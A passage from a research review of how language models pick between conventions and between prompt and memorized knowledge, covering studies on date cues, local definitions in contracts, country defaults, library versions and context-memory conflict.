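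The last figure can be reconciled with the work on temporal heads, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two experiments removed different things. Park and colleagues switched off whole heads, which also removed whatever those heads carried from the year. Niwa and colleagues removed only what heads carried from the name. By the time heads carry information from the name, the year has already altered the name's activation, so those heads don't have to respond to the year themselves.

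On the direct route, heads carry information about the year straight to the final word. The researchers took the difference in this information between the 2020 and 2010 runs and added it to the 2010 run, which gave a recovery of 0.37 to 0.49. When they held the MLPs at the final word fixed, the recovery fell to 0.01 or less. The MLPs therefore turn the information from the heads into a preference for Juventus, and a separate measurement showed that they do this in the upper layers.

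The effects of the two routes mostly add up. Niwa and colleagues allowed the year to reach only the name, only the final word, or both, and measured how much each arrangement favored the right answer. The two separate gains summed to within 7% of the joint gain in every model. Weakening the route through the name did not strengthen the direct one. Among questions that at least one route helped, both helped in 73% to 82%. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams, for unknown reasons. Together the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect, and the rest passed through other words.

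These results apply to English prompts in which the year comes first. In "Cristiano Ronaldo played in 2020 for", the name comes before the year, so the name's activation cannot contain the year, and the model would have to use another path. The filter also excluded questions that the models got wrong, so the study explains how selection works when it succeeds but not why it fails.

### When does a model learn to use a cue?

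A model can store an answer without being able to retrieve it from every kind of cue. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, using very small models trained on artificial text. In their example of the task, the model should continue "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". No word in the prompt means "country", so the model has to infer from the examples that it should give the country and not, say, the year of construction.

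The training text covered 256 subjects, with eight kinds of fact about each. Every passage was about a single subject, and the wording before each fact indicated its kind, much as "is in" suggests a place. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy at completing bare lists of subject-fact pairs was close to zero. The researchers then finetuned it on such lists, using only half of the subjects. Afterwards it could also complete lists that ended with one of the other subjects. Since finetuning had not covered the facts about those subjects, it must have taught the model how to retrieve facts it had already learned. This worked even when the finetuning lists had one to five filler words between subject and fact and the test lists had none.

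To explain the mechanism, Vasudeva and colleagues designed a simpler model that solves the task with two heads. One head raises the score of every fact of the right kind. The other lowers the score of every fact that does not belong to the subject. For the Parthenon, the scores would be:

| Possible answer | Right kind of fact? | Belongs to the Parthenon? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | yes, +1 | yes, 0 | 1 |
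| Italy | yes, +1 | no, −1 | 0 |
| Year the Parthenon was built | no, 0 | yes, 0 | 0 |
| Year the Colosseum was built | no, 0 | no, −1 | −1 |

Before finetuning, the head that finds the right kind of fact relies on an explicit word for the relation. Finetuning lets it use the earlier answers in the list, "Canada" and "Italy", instead, without changing the links between subjects and their facts. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, one or two training steps on each relevant set of weights are enough for this change. When they trained a small model of this type on the original text, two of its heads took on roles close to those in the design.

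In the larger artificial model, lists about the same kind of fact produced similar activations after finetuning, and the similarity grew with the number of examples. Replacing one of these activations with the average activation for another kind of fact shifted the answer towards that other kind. This is evidence that the model has a compact internal representation of the kind of fact requested, separate from the facts themselves.

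By analogy, a model might learn both sign conventions for work in thermodynamics from textbooks that name their field, yet fail to infer the field from a few solved problems. Ordinary models are less likely to have this difficulty, because web pages contain many lists that cover several subjects, while the artificial training text contained none. The analogy is also limited because the Parthenon's country and age are both true at once and don't compete as the two signs do.

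### Separate circuits or one adjusted representation?

The results so far suggest two possible mechanisms. In one, each answer has its own circuit, and a cue strengthens one of these circuits. In the other, the model has one representation of the subject, and the cue adjusts it before later layers turn it into an answer.

The results from the contradictory biographies favor separate circuits, because amplifying heads that support only one answer nearly always produced that answer. The Ronaldo experiment favors an adjusted representation, because the year changed the activation at his name, and copying that activation was enough to shift the prediction. But an adjusted representation doesn't explain the whole effect, since the direct route influences the answer without going through the name. The copying also doesn't establish whether the activation contains the word "Juventus" or something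 like "Ronaldo late in his career", from which later layers retrieve the club.

The two studies may differ mainly because their prompts differ. Nothing in "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" could adjust his representation towards one university, so both candidates are still available in the last layers. A year gives the model information it can use to select an answer in much earlier layers. To test this, researchers could put a different date on each of Cavalli's biographies, train a model on them, and patch it on prompts with and without a date. The results would support adjustment if the same heads supplied both universities and only their input changed with the date, and separate circuits if each university depended on different heads even when the prompt gave a date.

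Separate mechanisms can also produce what looks like a single piece of knowledge. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked the model directly, and they gave it prompts such as "In 2024 there" to find the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". In finetuned models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data, so each model seemed to have a single idea of the present.

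The two measures had little in common internally. In OLMo2-7B, the choice of tense depended on a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year, across layers 4 to 22. For the direct question, the words and layers that mattered changed with the phrasing. The researchers also trained a small model to read the date from its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator supplies. When they tested it with 351 different years, the model gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense matched that year in only 1.7%. Editing the weights could change either measure while leaving the other almost unchanged.

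### From dates to conventions

Almost all of this research uses dates as a proxy for conventions, which may matter. To use "2020", a model needs a separate fact about every footballer, which may be why the year's effect was so specific to each subject. The word "chemistry" changes the sign of W in the same way for every gas, so one general adjustment could be enough. An experiment like the one on Ronaldo could test this by taking the average difference between chemistry and physics prompts about some gases, adding it to a physics prompt about another gas, and checking whether the sign changes.

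A country is more like a convention than a date is, because a single country cue affects the answers to many questions. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese for the color of a pumpkin. When the question mentioned Japan, the model answered "green", the usual color there. The model therefore had the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

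They then looked for an internal adjustment that would do so in Gemma 2 9B. They used patching to choose the layers, then calculated a steering vector, the average activation for one set of questions minus the average for a contrasting set, such as the same questions with and without a statement of where the user lives. Adding this vector made the model's answers more local even when the prompt named no country. A vector from one task, such as recognizing local names, also worked on another, such as recognizing local cities, and across languages. This is better evidence for a general adjustment than anything in the research on dates. However, many of the questions offered one American and one local option, so a vector that only made the American option less likely would also have scored well.

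*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) is one of the few studies of a model's internals that involve units. It finds that models compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m using rules of thumb about the numbers and the units. But both units are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to choose one.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, studied that choice, but only through models' answers. They showed models a picture and a conversation with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a local shop, and asked for a temperature, distance or price. When asked directly, the best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. The models' choice of unit improved much more slowly with added hints. When the prompt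 told them to work out the user's background before answering, the stronger models closed most or all of the gap. These models had evidently learned which units each country uses and could recognize the country, but without that instruction they often did not use the country to choose the unit. No study has yet traced where inside a model this step fails.

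## Which convention does a model assume when the prompt names none?

People rarely state the conventions behind their questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that they tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable readings. A Canadian who asks about income tax may not think to mention Canada, and a chemistry student may not say that W is the work done on the gas. The model then has to rely on its default convention and on weak cues, such as the language of the prompt.

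The mixture formula predicts that, without a cue, a model will favor the convention most common in similar training text. That may be the best available guess, but the user often can't tell it was a guess.

### Words that a document redefines

Contracts and manuals often define a word once and use it in that sense from then on. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that limits the word "Trademarks" to the names listed in an attachment. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about any misuse of the Trademarks. Because of the definition, that duty does not cover a confusingly similar name outside the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, and right when it was also given the definition.

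Many systems search a long document and show the model only a few passages, which can easily omit the definition of a term. In Wu and Xiao's tests with contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. When the definition is missing, nothing in the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, so there is no context-memory conflict. The wrong answer is consistent with both, and the mistake can be found only by checking the rest of the contract.

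Wu and Xiao tested models on four-option multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a local definition. Models also drafted most of the questions. The material came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. In the invented vocabularies, Wu and Xiao could choose which terms were common words with a new meaning, which were made up, and which kept their usual meaning. The table gives the share of questions that two models got wrong without the definition.

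| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Made-up words caused fewer errors than redefined common words, probably because they have no usual meaning to mislead the model, which has to work from the surrounding text instead. Unfamiliarity was therefore not the main problem. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on every type of word, but redefining common words raised both models' error rates by similar amounts. GPT-6 Astra's error rate was 32 points higher for redefined words than for words with their usual meaning, and DeepSeek's was 29 points higher. GPT-6 Astra almost always follows a new definition that the prompt states, so the difficulty was not in applying definitions.

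### Do repeated answers or low confidence reveal the error?

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. The model's first answer was wrong on 229 questions. They then drew ten more answers to each question, with some randomness in word choice. On 93 of the 229 questions (41%), all ten repeated the same wrong answer, which Wu and Xiao call a stable error. The most frequent of the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229 (62%). This happened for 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of those on words with their usual meaning.

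Oddly, all ten samples gave the correct answer on another 61 of the 229 questions. The first run always took the most probable next word, so this would be very unlikely if the model had only picked a letter each time. The model may have written some text before choosing, or the two runs may have differed in another way.

Confidence was no better as a warning. If one wrong and one correct answer are picked at random, a useful warning signal should usually be stronger for the wrong one. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten samples was greater for the wrong answer in about 56% of such pairs, counting ties as half. The model's stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer in only 46%. Neither figure is reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. The confidence scores that another model, Jev, reports with each answer did somewhat better, at 64% across the invented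 vocabularies. This rose to 82% when the prompt explained the word, although the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong.

Consulting a second model also offers limited protection, because models often fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 29% of all the questions wrong, but 78% of the ones GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Wu and Xiao found that a small open model could predict fairly well which questions larger models would get wrong, but it needed the answer key, so the method is useful for building tests and doesn't help someone looking for an answer.

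### Where does the missing definition have to come from?

Wu and Xiao next gave DeepSeek V4 Flash different kinds of help with the same 761 questions. In one version, the model first wrote its own explanation of the word, given the general field but not the source.

| Help given | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
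| A model's summary of the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation was nearly useless because the model usually had no way to infer the local meaning. Some of the improvement from the source's definition could have come from shared wording, which makes an answer option easy to spot. But on 180 questions where no option stood out in this way, the source's definition raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

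The contracts were harder. Adding the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 of the 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. A definition may refer to another part of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built more closely around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. The measured benefit of a definition therefore seems to depend heavily on the choice of questions.

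The study's main weakness is that a model drafted the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source. Both supported the key on 18 questions about the invented vocabularies, 13 about contracts, 5 about the exchange and 3 about Reddit, so the results for the invented vocabularies are the most trustworthy. One of the researchers then examined 27 of the 80 questions, mostly ones on which the two models had disagreed, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. Removing those 14 left the count of 93 stable errors unchanged, but most of the keys remain unchecked.

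The study also doesn't show how often missing definitions mislead people in practice. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to test the limits of definitions rather than collecting them from real users. When they added definitions to an existing test in which models extract clauses from contracts, scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

### Which country's rules?

The answer to a question about tax or employment law usually depends on the country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country seven models assume when the prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. Each model received every prompt under three conditions: without a system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A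 bilingual annotator labeled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they used. A second person labeled 150 of them and agreed 83% of the time. The table combines the results for all seven models.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another place | Several | None in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 36% |
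| Helpful and concise | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| One answer only | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

The language of the prompt mattered more than where the model was developed. The four models from American developers used US rules in 43% of their English responses and in fewer than 1% of their Chinese ones. The three from Chinese developers used Chinese rules in 51% of their Chinese responses and 3% of their English ones. All seven models showed the same pattern.

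Asking for a helpful, concise answer mostly replaced comparisons between countries with general statements. Asking for only one answer had a much larger effect in English, tripling the share of responses based on US rules. That instruction contains no information about the user's location, so the models became more specific without any better reason to choose the United States.

Following the prompt's language may be reasonable. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, and the prompts used simplified characters, which are standard there but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so a model that has to guess would often be right. Wrong guesses affect people such as immigrants and international students, who may ask in their first language about the rules of the country they now live in. Wang and Suresh therefore recommend treating language as only a weak signal. They also caution that the Chinese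 and English prompts differ in wording as well as language, and that companies may add hidden instructions about location.

Results from a much larger test are consistent with language being a useful cue. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages, including many whose answers depend on the country, such as speed limits and voting ages. Four leading commercial models answered 65% to 78% of these country-dependent questions correctly in the original language. Translating them into English lowered every model's score, by 1.5 to 7.2 points more than translating questions with the same answer everywhere. Translation removes a cue to the country, which may explain the extra loss. But it also lowered scores on local facts that have only one answer, so the models may just recall local information better in the local language.

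### One language, many countries

A prompt's language is a poor guide to which country's convention applies when many countries share that language. The emergency number is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain, so a question about it in Spanish could have either answer. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, using 12 languages and covering 49 places. In the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50% of responses included the answer for the United States. Some overlap is unavoidable because countries often share an answer, as Indonesia and the US do with a drinking age of 21. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated that such coincidences would account for 26%.

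Models replaced the local answer with an American one in only 6.5% of responses, well below the 24-point difference. In one of these, a model answered a question in French about when "the constitution" was signed with the date of the US Constitution. In another 17.5%, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, a question in Korean about the international dialing code produced a list with the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. In a further 8.7%, several answers were valid for the language and the model chose the one that matched the US, such as 911 for a question in Spanish.

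This helps reconcile the result with Wang and Suresh's audit, where Chinese prompts almost never produced a response based on US rules. Wang and Suresh recorded the main country in each response, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any response that included the American answer, even as one item in a list.

The same distinction matters for their finding about instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models included the US answer more often than untuned versions did, and this increase correlated strongly (0.95) with the number of answers they listed. The measure itself partly produces this correlation, because the expected 26% assumes one answer per response. A careful model that listed the rules for many countries, including the US, would therefore score as heavily biased. Still, the lists often included the US when they did not have to.

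Among countries that share a language, models favored the larger ones. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than they would in an even spread, and those for Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador less often. The logarithm of population explained 41% of the variation between places. The mixture formula predicts such a link if larger populations write more of the training text, but Mor-Lan and colleagues did not measure how much text came from each country.

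What a name refers to can also depend on place. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a question about how long the "Twin Towers" took to build. The English reference answer is for the World Trade Center, and the Korean one is for the LG Twin Towers in South Korea. But many Korean speakers who ask this presumably mean the buildings in New York, so it is hard to set a correct default even for a test.

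### Which version of a library?

A function that works in one version of a library, a package of reusable code, may be absent from another. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow. The prompt asked the models to note a version beside each library in their Python code, but didn't say which version to use.

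The models often chose the same versions. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version notes named version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. For the numerical library numpy, 43% named version 1.24.3. The versions were also old. Depending on the model, the median choice came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent data, up to January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions dominate because they have had more time to accumulate in documentation and other people's code, but they did not test this directly.

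An old library version can be a valid choice and still conflict with the rest of the user's setup. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs passed an installation and consistency check under Python 3.10, but only 34% passed under Python 3.12. Many older libraries need a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

Old versions can also contain security flaws. Between 37% and 56% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one library version with a known vulnerability. The models did not choose all of these versions, because the team filled in the latest one wherever a model gave none. As with the redefined words, specific information helped more than a general warning. Telling GPT-5.4 to avoid vulnerable versions reduced its share of such tasks only from 46% to 44%, while naming a safer version for each library reduced it to 11%.

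The format of the answer affected whether models stated a version. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries when it wrote notes beside the code, but for only 6% when it wrote a separate list of the libraries the code needs.

### What would a good response be?

A model that isn't told which convention to use can ask, state an assumption and answer, or give the answer under several conventions. The best choice depends on the question. For the expanding gas, the model can cover both conventions in one sentence by saying that the internal energy rises by 60 J and that W is +40 J if it means work by the gas and −40 J if it means work on the gas. An answer covering tax law in a dozen countries would be long and mostly irrelevant, so asking makes more sense. But someone who wants an emergency number should not have to answer a question first.

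For legal and administrative questions, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for the user's location or briefly warn that rules differ. If it answers for one country, it should name that country at the start. They note that frequent questions would burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models respond to people looking for information, uses a similar standard. When a query gives no sign of a country, a response fails if it presents American laws, institutions or dollar amounts as universal. It passes if it prominently labels them as American or tells the user to check local rules.

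Models seem to ask for clarification much less often than they could. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when asked the question itself. Adding retrieved text made clarifying questions even rarer. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap in models' choice of units.

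There is less evidence on how often models state an assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) has a suitable scheme for AI agents that research a question and write a report, separating responses that ask for clarification, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Most of the other studies don't make this distinction. Wang and Suresh give the same label to a response that begins "In the United States" and one that applies US law without saying so. Their figure of 24% for English prompts without a system prompt is therefore an upper limit on how often models silently apply US law. Comparisons are easier to count and make up 46% of those English responses and 12% of the Chinese ones.

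Models probably did not often ask for the user's location in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test either. Of the instruction-tuned models' responses, 18% contained neither a valid local answer nor the American one. This group would include responses that only asked for the location, but also plain mistakes.

Wu and Xiao's multiple-choice format ruled out all three good responses. Their questions are also harder than one about tax, where a model can know that rules differ between countries and ask which one applies. In the clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks, only the capital letter hints that the word has a narrow meaning. To a lawyer, that capital suggests that the contract defines the word elsewhere. Wu and Xiao did not test whether a model that could search the whole document would look for that definition.

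## Does a model follow a convention that the prompt states?

Putting a definition in the prompt prevents many of the errors caused by missing definitions, but only if the model applies it even when another meaning is far more common in its training text. The mixture formula predicts that it will, because authors who write "let W be the work done on the gas" nearly always use W in that sense afterwards. In early tests, however, models often did not apply the stated definition.

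### Tests that change a familiar rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the left-hand digit counts nines instead of tens. In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63, while in base 10 the answer is 62. Another task involved programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Item 1 of the list [5, 8, 2] is 8 in Python and 5 in ThonPy.

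A wrong answer might only mean that the model had not understood the new rule, so the researchers also asked an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, but it still did much worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All four models tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

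Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill, since they mostly did better than chance, but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rule. They acknowledged that the changed tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and people in a hurry might also make mistakes in it. A low score can therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the influence of the usual rule.

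Redefinition tasks avoid most of this problem, because the model only has to use a word in a stated sense. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task redefined familiar terms. For example, when the prompt set π to 462 and asked for its first digit, the correct answer was 4, but larger models were more likely to answer as if π still had its usual value. The paper attributes such failures to a "strong prior", meaning that models relied on memorized information instead of following the prompt.

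*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gave evidence at the time that this trend might not last. It reported that still larger models improved again on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks, and that none of the tasks showed a continuing decline with size when the prompt included one worked example.

Some current models have almost no difficulty with redefinitions. Wu and Xiao gave three of them the contest's 1,244 redefinition items, all written by people:

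| Model | Followed the stated meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0% |

When the researchers removed the redefinitions, the two GPT models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. Their high scores therefore came from following the redefinitions and not from a tendency to choose unusual answers.

The DeepSeek result shows that the problem persists, because that model dates from September 2026. The result is also puzzling, since the slightly older DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 97% of the questions about invented vocabularies correctly when it had the source's definitions. Models may follow a definition more readily when it reads like a company's documentation than when it makes π equal to 462, but Wu and Xiao did not test this.

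A model can also follow a stated convention only partly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that take images or video as well as text. The prompt stated the scale of a scene and asked for a physical quantity. For four of the models, making the stated scale ten times larger typically made the answer only about five times larger. All eight were most accurate at the usual scale. The stated scale affected their answers least in ordinary internet footage and, in most cases, most when the clip had no background. A background contains other clues to size, so these models may have been combining the stated scale with the one the picture suggested. If so, they were merging two scales numerically, much as some students merge conventions.

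### A new interface or a named version

Programming gives a more practical test, because programmers often need a model to use a library that has changed since the model was trained. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to the interfaces of Python libraries. An interface specifies the names of a library's functions, the inputs they accept and the results they return. Of the changes, 128 modified a function, 45 replaced an outdated one and 97 added a new one. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and ten open models with up to 34 billion weights. All the models' training data ended in 2023, before any of the changes.

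The researchers asked each model for a short program that used the changed function, then ran every program that used the change at least in part.

| Contents of the prompt | Programs that used the change | Share of those that ran | Share of all programs that used the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
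| The same, with an instruction to reason first | 94.3% | 67.9% | 60% |
| The same, with an instruction to check the code afterwards | 95.0% | 73.9% | 67% |

The first two columns of figures give equal weight to the three kinds of change, and the last column pools all 2,970 programs. Documentation made the largest difference. Checking the program after writing it helped more than reasoning beforehand, which added little. With all of this help, 80% of GPT-4o mini's programs used the change and ran.

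Ashik and colleagues emphasize that outdated habits persist, but their breakdown of the remaining errors suggests that such habits explain only some of the failures. In the last row of the table, 195 programs did not use the change, and only about 32 of them used just the old function. About 82 others left out something the update required, which might also reflect an old habit. Another 781 programs used the change but did not run. Wrong inputs caused about 27% of these failures, and the breakdown does not show how many of those inputs came from the older version.

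Not every item involves a conflict between conventions, either, because a newly added function has no old usage to conflict with. The modified functions test such a conflict best, and they caused the most trouble. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that used a modification ran.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on invented changes. They told each model that a function in its own earlier solution was now deprecated, which means that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using it, which is somewhat reasonable because the announcements were false and some concerned basic Python operators that are unlikely ever to disappear. When the prompt named a replacement, the largest model was much more likely than the other two to use both the old and the new function in one program. The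 student who mixed the two sign conventions for work did something similar.

A prompt can also name a convention without stating its rules. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gave models 328 Python problems, each specifying a library version released between 2014 and 2023. In version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn, for example, the inputs `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` replace the older `bw`, but GPT-4o mini still used `bw`. Most of the models had probably seen the required versions in training, so they had to recall the right version's rules without confusing them with those of other versions.

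The best models solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, solved 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (49%) and GPT-4.1 (49%), all from 2025, did about as well. Some of the failures were presumably ordinary programming mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, raising Llama 3.1 from 30% to 37% but lowering o1 to 41%. Letting a model see the error message from a failed test and try again helped more consistently, and raised GPT-4.1 to 63%. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

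A version number identifies a convention without explaining it, as the word "chemistry" does in a question about a gas. Full documentation is more like the equation ΔU = Q + W with a definition of W beside it. The two programming studies used different models and problems, so they do not show how much worse models do when the prompt leaves out the rules.

### Why does a conflict matter more in some tasks?

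In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze varied the task while keeping the conflicting information the same. They first found questions that each model answered consistently, then paired them with three kinds of passage. For example, a model might answer that a rolling boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One passage would support that answer, another would give a plausible alternative such as the gravity of Mars, and a third would give an implausible one, an alien dance party.

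The contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Every other task suffered, including those in which the model had to answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or report both views. The tests covered five open models and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one it agreed with. When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was as follows:

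| Passage | GPT-5.2's accuracy from its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

GPT-5.2 therefore relied on its own knowledge when it should have used only the passage, and on the passage when it should have used only its own knowledge. A general preference for either source cannot explain both errors. The researchers' explanation is that a conflict hurts performance more when a task requires more knowledge. A model can copy a sentence just by finding it, but to answer in its own words it has to work out what the passage implies, partly by using the same stored knowledge that the passage contradicts. By the same reasoning, a model could copy ΔU = Q + W perfectly and still make W positive for an expanding gas, because it uses what it has learned about work to decide the sign.

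The right response to a conflict also depends on the request. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that "based on this document" and "based on your own knowledge" call for opposite answers to the same question. A model that always followed the prompt's claims would fail when asked to check a document for mistakes.

The same paper distinguishes two reasons why a model may keep its stored answer when the prompt contradicts it. The model may have seen the answer often, or its sources may all agree on it. Textbooks often include a sign convention for work, but they do not all use the same one. A model might therefore give up its default sign more readily than an equally familiar fact such as the capital of France. This is only an inference, because the paper studied facts, not conventions, using page views and edits as measures.

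Sun, Bai and Dredze also tried two ways of strengthening the passage. Adding an explanation of the contradiction made models follow the passage more, but it also misled them when they were supposed to use their own knowledge. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation made models follow it at least as much and misled them less. Restating a convention might help users in a similar way, although the study tested claims about the world rather than definitions.

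The problem also affects grading. In a small check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the graders agreed with each other. In one case, it was supposed to compare an answer with an answer key, but it marked the answer wrong because the passage it was based on gave dangerous advice about toothache. A model that grades chemistry homework could similarly reject a correct sign if it defaults to the physics convention.

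### What shifts the balance between prompt and memory?

*Memory vs. Context?*, a September 2026 study of 31 open models, tested how much the model and the wording affect whether an answer comes from memory or from the prompt. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, partly because some smaller models had never learned the facts. The smaller Pythia models and the GPT-2 models, for example, could not name any of the authors in a set of questions about books.

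Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models 13 percentage points less likely to give the memorized answer. It made the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions 21 points more likely to give it, and those trained to reason 5 points less likely.

Wording could matter even more. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorized answers by up to 95 points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points. An irrelevant passage of about 100 words on plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%. In several other models, the same passage lowered it.

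These results show that testing a model with only one prompt template can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score would be more informative alongside results for the same definitions in several wordings and positions. But the results do not mean that a model follows a stated convention only when it is worded a certain way. The prompt contains no instruction to pretend that London is the capital of Poland, so "Warsaw" is a good answer. "In this problem, W is the work done on the gas" is an instruction about how to read a symbol, and following it doesn't require accepting anything false.

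### Do some heads serve the prompt and others memory?

If a model used separate parts to recall a memorized answer and to copy an answer from the prompt, a developer could make it follow stated conventions by weakening the parts that recall. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported such a division in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the false statement that the capital of France is Rome and traced how the models produced either Rome or Paris. In the later layers, they found "memory heads" that retrieved Paris from stored knowledge and "context heads" that copied Rome from the prompt.

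They then switched off one group or the other in eight models. Without the most important context heads, the average share of memorized answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. Without the most important memory heads, the share of answers from the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is good evidence that the heads influenced the answers to these prompts, but all the main prompts had the same form, a short false sentence followed by a question.

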